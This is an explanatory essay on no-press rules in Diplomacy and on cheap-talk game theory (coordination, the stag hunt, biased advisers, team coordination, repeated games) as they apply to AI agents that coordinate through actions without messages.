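# No-press rules for AI agents: coordinating through actions without cheap talk

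## The no-press rule, Diplomacy and cheap talk

A no-press rule forbids the players of a game from sending each other messages. They still see each other's moves, so they can communicate only through how they play. The name comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which people normally spend more time negotiating than writing down their moves. Many people also play it without negotiating, and researchers have used this version for decades to test computer players. Economists and AI researchers study the same restriction in simpler games, among language models and among programs that set prices. They ask what changes when agents lose free messages, how much the agents can still cooperate, and why anyone would deliberately impose such a handicap.

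### How Diplomacy works

The idea for Diplomacy came partly from the card game Hearts. In *The Invention of Diplomacy*, Allan Calhamer recalled that Hearts went best when the other players combined against the leader, and that players who failed to see this spoiled the contest. If players could negotiate, they could persuade one another to combine. Calhamer finished the design in 1954 and paid for the first 500 sets in 1959, after the major companies had turned it down.

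Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), each player takes one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players assign the powers at random, which is the only luck in the game. The map has 34 supply centers, and a power can keep one army or fleet for each center it controls. Russia starts with four centers and the others with three, which leaves 12 unowned. The first power to control 18, a majority, wins. Before that happens, the surviving players can agree to a draw.

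On each turn the players negotiate, secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, or support another unit by adding its strength to that unit's attack or defense. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army from one coast to another. All units are equally strong and only one fits in a province, so a unit needs support to push out another that stays in place.

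*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how orders interact. France wants to move a unit from Paris into Burgundy, which is empty. If the German unit in Munich stays where it is, the move succeeds. If Germany also orders Munich to Burgundy, the two units are equally strong and both stay where they started, which players call a bounce. But if France also orders its unit in Marseille to support the move, it has two units against one and takes Burgundy.

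Now suppose Italy has a unit in Piedmont, next to Marseille, and orders it to attack Marseille. The attack cuts the French support even if it fails, so the count goes back to one against one and the French and German units bounce again. Under the rulebook, any attack on a supporting unit cancels the support, unless the attack comes from the province at which the support is aimed. A unit in Burgundy would have had to drive the French out of Marseille to cancel the support.

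Germany could not have kept France out of Burgundy without Italy. Players depend on each other like this throughout the game, and Anthony and colleagues go as far as saying that no player can win without help from others. But all orders are revealed together, so Italy had to attack Marseille on the same turn that France used it for support, without seeing the French or German orders.

Helping an attack directly takes even more precision. A player may support another player's unit without the owner's consent, and the owner cannot refuse the support. The supporting unit must be able to reach the destination itself, it gives up its own move for the turn, and its order must name the exact move the other unit makes. In the rulebook's example, an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich into Silesia, but Munich goes to Tyrolia. The support has no effect, even on the move to Tyrolia, and the army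 in Bohemia has wasted its turn. Convoy orders must match the other unit's move in the same way.

Players who can talk can tell each other their orders, but silent players must guess them. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) reports that a unit has 26 possible orders on average. Most of those orders make little sense on any given turn, so the odds of guessing right are better than one in 26. Defensive support is easier to give without talking, because an order to support a unit in place works whether that unit is holding, supporting or convoying, and fails only if it tries to move. A silent player can therefore support a neighbor's defense with fair confidence, but supporting the neighbor's attack is much riskier.

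### Allies in a game with one winner

Diplomacy players help one another even though the game is usually called zero-sum. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a seven-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other six together lose. "Constant-sum" is more literal, since the scores in the paper always add up to 1. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, the players have nothing to gain by cooperating, but with three or more players, two can gain together at the expense of a third.

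*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game called Matching to show how two players can gain by coordinating against a third. Three players each pick one of two actions, and their payoffs always total 1. If all three pick the same action, each gets 1/3. If one player's pick differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. If the third player picks the same action every time, the other two do best by both choosing the opposite one, which raises each of their payoffs from 1/3 to 1/2 and leaves the third player with nothing.

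Switching is risky, though, because a player who switches to the opposite action when the partner fails to follow becomes the odd one out and gets zero. Hughes and colleagues call a situation like this an alliance dilemma, and when they drew 1,000 three-player games at random from one simple family, 54% contained one. That percentage depends on the family they sampled, so it is weak evidence of how common such dilemmas are in the world. When two learning agents each adjusted their own play by trial and error while facing a stubborn third player, they settled on copying that player and taking 1/3 each, unless they happened to start at the better solution.

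Diplomacy has the same structure on a far larger board. Two neighbors who support each other can take centers from a third power, which raises their joint share of the fixed total of 34. But only one player can reach 18, so each ally knows that the other may at some point do better by attacking, and the rules don't prevent it. Calhamer left alliances unenforced partly for realism and partly because binding agreements would have required adding contract law to a parlor game.

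### Press and cheap talk

The word "press" goes back to postal Diplomacy. McCrumb, in *Press in Diplomacy*, uses it for the small articles about the game that postal players wrote alongside their moves. In AI research it covers any message between players, and Paquette and colleagues distinguish three versions of the game:

- In full press, often just called press, players can send one another private messages.
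- In public press, every message is an announcement that all seven can read.
- In no press, players send no messages at all.

Orders work the same way in all three versions. Players write them privately and everyone sees them afterwards, so even in a no-press game a player can use an order as a signal. People also play no-press games outside research. Of the 156,468 games between people that Paquette and colleagues collected, 33,279 were no-press games on the standard map, against 105,266 with full press and 1,290 with public press. Researchers now use full press too, as in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), where language models negotiate with one another.

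Full press allows the kind of message that economists call cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, both require the communication to be costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. A message is costless if sending it does not in itself change what anybody earns. It is nonbinding if the sender stays free to do something else, and nonverifiable if nobody can check it.

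France gives up nothing by promising to support Germany into Burgundy, and under the rulebook neither conversations nor written agreements bind a player. Orders stay secret until the reveal, so Germany has to act before it can check the promise. Afterwards everyone can see whether France kept its word, but by then the turn is over. Experiments with language models copy this arrangement closely. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), each agent sends one short sentence before choosing its action and is told that messages are not binding commitments.

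Talk is "cheap" only in the sense that sending a message does not directly affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin stress that talk can still change payoffs a great deal, because people respond to what they hear. In Diplomacy, for example, Germany may lose a province by believing a false promise.

Binding agreements resemble cheap talk, but they remove some of an agent's options, which ordinary Diplomacy talk cannot do. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes agents that negotiate contracts about their next moves, for instance that one player must not move from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseille.

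An action can also convey information as a costly signal. In the standard economic example, an able job applicant takes a degree that a less able one would find too much trouble, so the employer learns something about the applicant's ability from the degree. The employer could not learn the same from a statement like "I am able" if everyone had reason to make it.

An order in Diplomacy changes the board however other players interpret it, and the unit that carries it out cannot do anything else that turn. When a player chooses a move partly to communicate with the others, the move is an action signal, and under a no-press rule action signals are the only means of communication left. A player posting as Octavious (2018), in *Is it still Diplomacy if there is no press?*, argued that in silent games players can mislead but cannot lie, because they cannot make promises. That seems right as far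 as it goes. A power that supports its neighbor for three turns and attacks on the fourth defies its neighbor's expectations without breaking a promise.

### Coordination and cooperation

Silence can get in the way of two rather different things, and Farrell and Rabin have a small example of each.

In the first, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the station. If they go to the same good restaurant, each gets 3 points. If they go to different good ones, neither gets anything. Their interests do not conflict, but if each picks a good one at random, they will meet only one time in three. This is a problem of coordination, which means choosing actions that fit together.

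In the second example the two run a joint enterprise, and each chooses high or low effort. These are the payoffs, with Susan's first:

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Whatever Roberto does, Susan earns one point more by slacking, and the same holds for Roberto. Yet if both slack, they get 6 each when they could have had 7. The difficulty is cooperation, not uncertainty about what the other might do. Cooperating means acting for joint benefit when one could gain, at least for the moment, by not doing so. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma.

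Diplomacy often requires coordination and cooperation at once. Suppose France and Italy both want to attack Germany, and France needs its Marseille unit to do it. They have to attack the same target on the same turn, which is coordination. Once the French unit leaves, Marseille is an undefended supply center next to the Italian unit in Piedmont, and Italy has to leave it alone, which is cooperation. So if players help each other less effectively when they can't talk, that alone doesn't show that they trust each other less, because they may have guessed wrong about which target the other would attack.

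### How researchers score the agents

Many games between good players end in a draw, so counting wins would throw away much of the information. Gray and colleagues mostly use the sum-of-squares score. If player *i* holds Cᵢ supply centers at the end, then

score of player *i* = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

The seven scores add up to 1, so the average is 1/7, or about 14.3%. The main alternative is draw-size scoring, which splits the point equally among all survivors. The two can differ a lot. Here is an invented draw in which five powers survive:

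| Supply centers | Share of the 34 centers | Sum-of-squares score | Draw-size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35.3% | 52.2% | 20% |
| 8 | 23.5% | 23.2% | 20% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 13.0% | 20% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 5.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 5.8% | 20% |

Sum-of-squares scoring heavily favors the leader. A player with no hope of reaching 18 centers still has good reason to take another one under sum-of-squares, but almost none under draw-size scoring, except to knock someone out of the draw or avoid being knocked out. An agent trained on one system therefore has somewhat different reasons to keep an ally than an agent trained on the other.

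To compare two agents, researchers usually have one copy of agent A play one power and six copies of agent B play the rest. If A and B were the same program, A would average 14.3%, so a score clearly above that counts in A's favor. Researchers often then swap the roles and put one B among six A's. Anthony and colleagues interpret such results using an idea from evolutionary biology, asking whether a lone newcomer could invade an established population. In their tests against a reference population, they also draw the newcomer's country at random, which matters because the powers are not equally strong. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won outright 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%.

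Percentages from different papers are not always comparable. Anthony and colleagues give 1 for a win, an equal share to each survivor if the game runs out of time, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is still 1/7, but a score of 20% under this system does not mean the same as 20% under sum-of-squares scoring. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept the one-against-six format but filled the other six seats with people, who were all anonymous during the game.

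The test also has a weakness that matters more in silent games than in chess. The six copies of B share their habits, including any conventions they have for helping one another, which work only if the other players follow them too. The lone A may know none of these conventions. It can therefore score poorly either because its tactics are weak or because it has good tactics but can't interpret its neighbors' moves, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

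## What free messages add to a single decision

When players choose once, at the same moment, and never meet again, nobody can reward or punish anyone afterwards, so a message can matter only by changing what the listener believes about the facts or the speaker's plans. Game theorists analyze such choices by looking for equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by being the only one to change strategy. Many games have several equilibria, and players who can't talk may have trouble settling on the same one.

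### Which promises are credible

Susan and Roberto are choosing a restaurant, and Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Farrell and Rabin call a message like this self-signaling if Susan wants Roberto to believe it when, and only when, it is true. They call it self-committing if, once Roberto believes it, Susan does best by going. Her message is both, so Roberto can believe her and each gets 3 points.

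If they couldn't talk, they could both go to the worse restaurant by the station, provided everyone in town thinks of it as the obvious place to meet. They would meet every time, but a meal there is worth only 1 point each, no more than they would average by picking good restaurants at random.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort, Susan's promise to work hard fails both tests. Roberto's high effort is worth 2 points to her whether she works or slacks, so she wants him to believe the promise even if it is false. If he believes it, she still does better by slacking. He also does better by slacking, even if he is sure she will work. So both slack, no matter how long they talk first.

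By this reasoning, the two prisoners would still betray each other if they shared a cell and could talk. This conclusion assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. Farrell and Rabin note that people in experiments often act as if they want to cooperate as long as the other player does too, and for such people the game is one of coordination, where talk can help.

### Battle of the Sexes

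Talk is less straightforward when players want to coordinate but disagree about how. In the game called Battle of the Sexes, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a prize fight. Pat's payoff comes first:

| | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat: fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at the opera and meeting at the fight are both equilibria, but if Pat and Chris can't talk, they have no obvious way to choose between them. Farrell analyzed this kind of problem for two firms considering entering a market with room for only one. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford 1998) sets out the method, which assumes that the players can't tell their roles apart. Both must therefore follow the same rule, so each goes to their own favorite with the same probability *p*.

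In equilibrium *p* must leave each player indifferent between the two venues, because a player who strictly preferred one would always go there. Pat's expected payoffs are:

- opera: 2 × (1 − *p*), since Chris goes to the opera with probability 1 − *p*
- fight: 1 × *p*

These are equal when *p* = 2/3. Pat and Chris meet only if exactly one of them gives way, which happens with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Each gets 2/3 of a point on average, less than the 1 point a player would get by always giving way to a partner who knew it.

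Now let them announce their plans simultaneously before they go. Farrell's method assumes that if both name the same venue they go there, and that otherwise they ignore the announcements and play as they would have in silence, which is worth 2/3. Let *q* be the probability that a player names their own favorite. Pat's expected payoffs become:

- naming the opera: 2 × (1 − *q*) + 2/3 × *q*
- naming the fight: 1 × *q* + 2/3 × (1 − *q*)

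These are equal when *q* = 4/5, and each player then gets 14/15, or about 0.93. The announcements match only 32% of the time, but Pat and Chris sometimes meet even when their announcements differ, so their overall probability of meeting is 28/45, or about 62%.

More rounds of talk help surprisingly little. With two rounds, a failed first announcement matters less because the players have another chance to agree. They therefore name their own favorites more often at first, with probability 16/17, and end up with 254/255 each. Further rounds bring the payoff closer to 1 but never above it. This fits a general result of Rabin's, which Farrell and Rabin describe. Given enough rounds, each player should expect at least what they would get in the other's favorite equilibrium, because they can always say "You choose."

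A shared coin flip works much better. If Pat and Chris both see the coin land and both understand that heads means opera and tails means fight, neither gains by going elsewhere alone. They always meet, and each gets an average payoff of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

| | Chance of meeting | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 44% | 0.67 |
| One round of announcements | 62% | 0.93 |
| Two rounds | 66% | 0.996 |
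| Unlimited rounds (limit) | 67% | 1 |
| Shared coin | 100% | 1.5 |

The coin works without messages. So does a convention such as "always the opera," which is less fair but brings the players together every time. A silent pair with a good convention can therefore do better than a pair who can argue. Farrell and Rabin make the same point, and add that players could imitate a coin by talking. Each says "odd" or "even" at random, and they go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they differ. Neither player can shift the odds alone. But Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would talk like this, and expect each player to argue for their own favorite.

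Letting only one player speak also removes the problem. If Pat alone can announce a plan, Pat says "opera" and Chris follows, so Pat gets 2 and Chris gets 1. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found that one-way messages were the most effective kind in a laboratory version of the game.

The exact figures depend on strong assumptions. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, accept the silent equilibrium as a reasonable guess for this game but object that inexperienced players can't generally reason their way to an equilibrium. Crawford (2017), in *Let's Talk It Over*, dropped the equilibrium assumption and found only partial support for Farrell's assumptions about how players use language. So 14/15 is best taken as an illustration of how disagreement uses up the gains from talking, not as a forecast of what people or programs will score.

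### Aumann's objection

What if both players prefer the same equilibrium but one of them could be badly hurt by trying for it? Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, raised a well-known objection to promises in such games. In Farrell and Rabin's telling, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
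|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. Suppose Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag gives Calliope 9*p* on average, while hunting rabbits gives 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Stag is at least as good only if 8*p* ≥ 7, so Calliope must be at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will hunt stag. A player with even a modest doubt should therefore hunt rabbits, which earns up to 2 points less than the 9 each player would get if both hunted stag.

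A promise from Artemis to hunt stag may not fix this. The promise is self-committing, since if Calliope believes it, Artemis gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signaling, because Artemis would make it whatever she had decided. Even if she has decided to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because that leaves Artemis without competition and raises her payoff from 7 to 8. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do."

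Calliope needs odds of seven to one that Artemis will hunt stag before she joins the stag hunt. If she starts at even odds, then by Bayes' rule a promise could move her that far only if an Artemis who meant to hunt stag were seven times as likely to make it as one who didn't. By Aumann's argument, both are equally likely to make it, so the promise shouldn't change Calliope's odds.

This result depends on the payoff of 8 for hunting rabbits beside a stag hunter. If that payoff were 6 and Artemis planned to hunt rabbits, she would prefer that Calliope hunt rabbits too, so a false promise would hurt Artemis. The promise would then be credible by both tests.

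Farrell and Rabin concede that the argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters considerably to coordinate on the stag. Ellingsen and Östling offer an explanation of why Calliope would listen. In their model, the simplest players choose at random and report their choice honestly, and each higher level of player responds to the level just below. Calliope has a reason to trust the promise because she allows for an honest speaker. A more sophisticated Artemis, who expects to be trusted, does best by promising to hunt stag and then doing it. If both players reason at least two levels above the simplest, they both hunt stag.

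Aumann's argument is about players who are certain that everyone is calculating. Ellingsen and Östling deny that players have that certainty, so I would not call this a refutation of Aumann.

 

In *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, Crawford (2018) still judged that existing theory falls well short of explaining why communication matters so much.

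### How much an interested adviser can convey

So far the speakers have talked about their plans, but they may also know facts that the listener doesn't. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much of this knowledge a message can convey when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version with an adviser and a decision maker. The adviser knows a number *t* between 0 and 1, such as the right budget for some problem, and the decision maker thinks every value is equally likely. The decision maker wants to set the budget at *t*, while the adviser wants it at *t* + *b*, where *b* is a bias they both know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the budget and that side's ideal.

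Exact reports break down. If the decision maker took them at face value, the adviser would report *t* + *b*. If the decision maker subtracted *b* to compensate, the adviser would add it twice. But a vaguer message can survive. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high," depending on whether *t* is below some threshold *T*. The decision maker then picks the middle of the range, *T*/2 after "low" and (1 + *T*)/2 after "high." At the threshold the adviser must be indifferent, so the adviser's ideal, *T* + *b*, has to lie halfway between those two budgets:

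*T* + *b* = *T*/2 + 1/4, which gives *T* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants a budget of 0.4. Saying "low" produces a budget of 0.15 and saying "high" produces 0.65, both 0.25 away from what the adviser wants. If the truth is a little lower, "low" produces the closer budget, so the adviser says "low" honestly.

A smaller bias allows finer categories. An equilibrium with *N* categories exists if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so a bias of 0.05 allows up to three and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved the general pattern for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) identified mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

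When interests are completely opposed, as in a two-player zero-sum game, no useful message is possible. Any information that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, so the speaker would do better to withhold it. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2024 graduate slides on cheap talk include the formal result that every equilibrium in such games gives the same payoffs as one in which the speaker babbles, meaning that its messages are unrelated to what it knows.

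Babbling is an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game, even between players who want exactly the same thing. If the listener ignores all messages, the speaker loses nothing by talking nonsense, and if the speaker talks nonsense, the listener is right to ignore it. So adding a message channel never removes the equilibria that players had without one, and theory alone can't guarantee that they will use the channel well. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd among people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They also point out that the words are arbitrary. A job applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer knew the code.

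Diplomacy players all see the whole board, so the private information they could share is mostly about their own plans. The adviser's problem is closer to games such as bridge, where players hold hidden cards.

### Allies who need a secret plan

Two allies who agree completely may still need to talk when an opponent is trying to predict their moves. Suppose the opponent has two provinces, east and west, and can guard only one. All three players choose at once, and the allies score 1 if they both attack the unguarded province and 0 otherwise. *Correlated Strategies and Team Coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyzes the same game with pennies instead of provinces.

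If the allies choose independently, attacking the east with probabilities *x* and *y*, they score *xy* on average when the east is open and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) when the west is open. An opponent who knows these probabilities will leave open whichever province gives the allies the lower average score. The allies do best by each attacking the east half the time and the west half the time, which guarantees them an average score of 1/4.

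They can't guarantee more than 1/4. The product of the two scores equals *x*(1 − *x*) times *y*(1 − *y*), and neither of these factors can exceed 1/4. The product therefore can't exceed 1/16, so the two scores can't both be above 1/4.

If the allies can plan in secret, they can toss one coin to decide which province they both attack. The opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the allies score 1/2 on average. They can't guarantee more, because the opponent can guard at random. Without a secret plan, they can either choose unpredictably and attack different provinces half the time, or both always attack one particular province, which the opponent can then guard.

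Public messages ("public press" in Diplomacy) don't help here. If one ally announces "east" to everybody, the opponent guards the east. A coin flip doesn't help either if the opponent can see it and knows what it means, although a coin flip was all that Pat and Chris needed. Private messages could double the allies' guaranteed score.

The general concept behind the 1/4 is the team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). It gives a team the highest payoff it can guarantee when its members share a goal but randomize independently. Iimura showed in *On the Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (2024) that such equilibria exist in a broader class of games, including some with infinitely many strategies.

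Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) studied bounds on how much a team loses by being unable to correlate its choices in *Team–Maxmin Equilibrium*. The loss can be far more than half. If an opponent has ten provinces and enough units to guard all but one, two allies with a secret plan can pick a province at random together and both hit the open one 1/10 of the time. If they choose independently, they can guarantee this only 1/100 of the time.

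These guarantees assume an opponent who anticipates the allies' odds. If the opponent instead has to reveal its odds first, one of the two provinces is open at least half the time. The allies can then both attack that province and score at least 1/2 without a secret plan, as long as they have a convention for ties. Allies therefore lose the most from silence when the opponent has learned how they play.

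Farina also points out that the members of a team can coordinate without exchanging messages if they share a signal. Two programs could read the same clock, feed the time into the same random number generator and use the result to choose where to attack. As long as the opponent can't reproduce the calculation, the programs score 1/2. A no-press rule wouldn't stop them, because it only bans messages between players during the game. Anyone who wants agents to choose independently also has to check what code, random seeds and prior agreements they share.

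### Where silence is costly

What players lose by being silent depends on the kind of decision, and so does what they could use in place of messages:

| Kind of decision | What silence costs | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fully opposed interests, or a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | Nothing, if players are self-interested | None needed |
| Several equilibria, as in Battle of the Sexes | Players may miss each other or settle on a worse equilibrium | A convention or a public coin |
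| Allies against an opponent who anticipates them | Secret joint plans | A shared random signal the opponent can't read |
| Private facts and partly shared interests | Some of the information | A costly signal |

The stag hunt belongs in the second row if Farrell and Rabin are right and in the first if Aumann is.

When France and Italy attack Germany together in Diplomacy, private messages can help them agree on a target and keep Germany uncertain about which one they chose. But if this were the last turn of the game and Italy gained by taking the undefended Marseille, France couldn't rely on Italy's promise to stay out, so it would lose nothing if a no-press rule prevented that promise. Any reason for Italy to hold back has to come from later turns.

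## What actions can say over repeated turns

If France and Italy expect more turns after this one, Italy has to weigh the risk of French retaliation before it takes the undefended Marseille. More turns also give silent players time to signal through their actions and respond to each other's signals.

### How Diplomacy players signal with orders

Paquette and colleagues list several things that no-press players communicate with orders. They declare war by moving units into threatening positions, use supports to offer alliances and suggest attacks, and propose a draw by ordering convoys to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Some typical signals:

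| Intended meaning | Order | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's be allies" | Italy's army in Venice supports Austria's fleet in Trieste | Strengthens Trieste if the fleet stays |
| "Attack Belgium" | Germany's army in Holland supports a French move from Picardy to Belgium | Strengthens the attack if France happens to make it |
| "Let's both stay out of Burgundy" | France sends armies from Paris and Marseille to Burgundy, where they bounce | Keeps a lone German army out for one turn |
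| "Let's call it a draw" | A fleet convoys another player's army to Switzerland | None |

The support from Venice works as an offer because Austria did not ask for it. Austria can recognize it as friendly even if the fleet leaves Trieste that turn and the support has no effect. The German support will probably have no effect either, since France had no warning of it, but France can make the attack on the next turn if it likes the idea.

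The bounce in Burgundy is riskier. France soon needs those two armies elsewhere, and when it withdraws them it doesn't know whether Germany has accepted the arrangement.

Late in the game, a player can also decline to build units it is entitled to, which suggests it has no plans to expand.

### Impossible orders

The convoy to Switzerland can't do anything on the board, so players can use it only if the game accepts orders that break the rules. Szykman (1995), in *Communication in No-Press Diplomacy*, reports that the programs that ran Diplomacy games by email, known as judges, rejected a support order unless the supporting unit could itself move to the province in question. They were much laxer about convoys, checking only that the first unit was a fleet, the second was an army and the army's destination was on land. A player could order a fleet in a coastal province to "convoy" an army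 between two inland provinces, and the judge would print the order in the results for everyone to read.

In no-press Diplomacy, Germany could invite England to join an attack on France by ordering a fleet in the North Sea to convoy an English army from London to Brest, even if there is no fleet in the English Channel to complete the route. The standard map has 56 land provinces, so with 20 armies on the board, a single fleet could choose among more than 1,000 orders of this kind. The order uses up the fleet's turn, but if the fleet has nothing better to do, Germany gives up nothing, and the impossible order works as public cheap talk with a limited set of messages.

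Other games accept only valid orders. Paquette and colleagues call the permissive rule "check" and the strict one "no-check." Their own game engine rules out invalid orders, and their agent chooses only among valid ones, so it can't use an impossible order involving Switzerland to propose a draw. The strict rule prevents players from signaling with impossible orders, but some legal orders also have no effect. A player can still support a unit that nobody can attack, and the others may well take it as a gesture.

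### A support order compared with a message

Suppose Italy supports Trieste from Venice on the first turn. Italy could have sent Austria a private message instead, such as "I won't attack you this year."

| | Private message | Support order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | None | One of Italy's three units spends the turn in Venice |
| Arrival | Before Austria writes its orders | After Austria's orders are final |
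| Audience | Austria | All the players |
| Ambiguity | As little as Italy wants | Considerable |
| Credibility | Italy could send it whatever it planned | Proves what Italy did this turn, but not what it will do next |

What Italy gives up by offering support depends on what else the army could have done. If Italy would have kept it in Venice as a guard anyway, it gives up no more by ordering the support than by sending the message.

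The delay can be more serious. If Austria feared an Italian attack, it has already spent the spring turn guarding against one. It can't return the favor until fall, so the two players need a whole game year to exchange one friendly gesture each, when a minute of conversation could have settled the matter. Russia and Turkey also see the support and may decide to work together against the new pair. With private messages, Italy could have courted Austria and Turkey at the same time.

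Austria also has to guess whether Italy is offering a truce for one turn, a lasting alliance or a promise to support Trieste again in the fall. If Austria relies on a second support and Italy's army goes elsewhere, Austria may lose Trieste and blame Italy for breaking a promise Italy never meant to make.

The Italian army is still next to Trieste and can attack in the fall. How far Austria should trust Italy's support depends on how likely a hostile Italy would have been to offer it. Suppose Austria starts at even odds that Italy is friendly, and thinks a friendly Italy would offer the support 60% of the time and a hostile one 20%. The support then raises the odds to three to one. But if a hostile Italy would be just as likely as a friendly one to offer it, to put Austria off its guard, the odds shouldn't change, and the support is no more informative than Artemis's promise to hunt stag.

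### When the threat of retaliation is enough

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much players can achieve without messages. In each round, the two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, after which both always defect.

Let a point in the next round be worth *δ* points now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. It can stand for impatience, for the chance that there will be another round, or for both. A player who expects the other to follow this strategy can compare two plans:

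- cooperate forever: 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)
- defect now: 5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both by 1 − *δ*, cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which gives

*δ* ≥ 1/2

A player who defects gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so the threat of permanent defection deters this only if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. The threat is believable because a player facing someone who always defects earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

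Messages wouldn't lower this threshold. A player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting, so the players couldn't agree on a punishment worse than permanent retaliation.

Sustaining cooperation takes more patience when players are more forgiving. If they punish a defection for only two rounds and then cooperate again, the defector loses at least as much as it gained only if *δ* + *δ*² ≥ 1, so *δ* must be at least about 0.62. One round of punishment is never enough when players discount the future at all, because the defector loses the same 2 points it gained, but a round later.

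The argument also fails if both players know which round is last. They will both defect in that round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In Diplomacy, unlike in this game, the players' ability to retaliate changes. A successful attack leaves the victim with fewer units to retaliate with, and a power that reaches 18 centers wins before anyone can punish it. So an alliance that was safe in the early years can become dangerous for one of its members even if neither member's attitude has changed.

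### Choosing an arrangement in silence

Retaliation can support many arrangements other than steady cooperation. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them (as stated in Sugaya, 2011, *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*).

In the game above, for instance, Susan could defect in every third round while Roberto always cooperates. Susan would average 3.67 points a round and Roberto 2. If Roberto is patient, he does better to accept this than to get 1 point a round forever. Both players defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

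If they can't talk, Roberto has to infer from Susan's moves which arrangement she has in mind. Her first defection could be the start of the lopsided pattern or a betrayal. If he treats it as a betrayal and retaliates permanently, both end up with 1 point a round, though both would have preferred either cooperative arrangement.

Players who can talk can explain in advance what they will punish. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested a game in which cooperation was an equilibrium as long as the players understood that cheating would be punished. Credible threats before play were the most effective messages, and promises to cooperate also helped. Players who had to choose from a limited set of messages made no credible threats, even though the set allowed threats of punishment. Silent players can make such a threat clear only by carrying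 it out, after cooperation has already broken down.

The chance to renegotiate helped cooperation in Cooper and Kühn's experiment, although some theorists had predicted it would hurt. They reasoned that talk might undermine threats. After a betrayal, both players would gain by agreeing to forget it, and a player who expects to be forgiven has less reason to cooperate.

### Betrayal or error

When players retaliate permanently, a single mistake ends cooperation. If each cooperative move has a 5% chance of being misread as a defection, two players have only a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of getting through 20 rounds without a misreading.

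In Diplomacy everyone sees the orders, so players are mostly unsure about each other's motives. If Austria and Russia both move to Galicia and bounce, each may have been trying to seize the province or to keep it empty. If they could send messages, they could at least ask, but without them they have to wait for the next turns.

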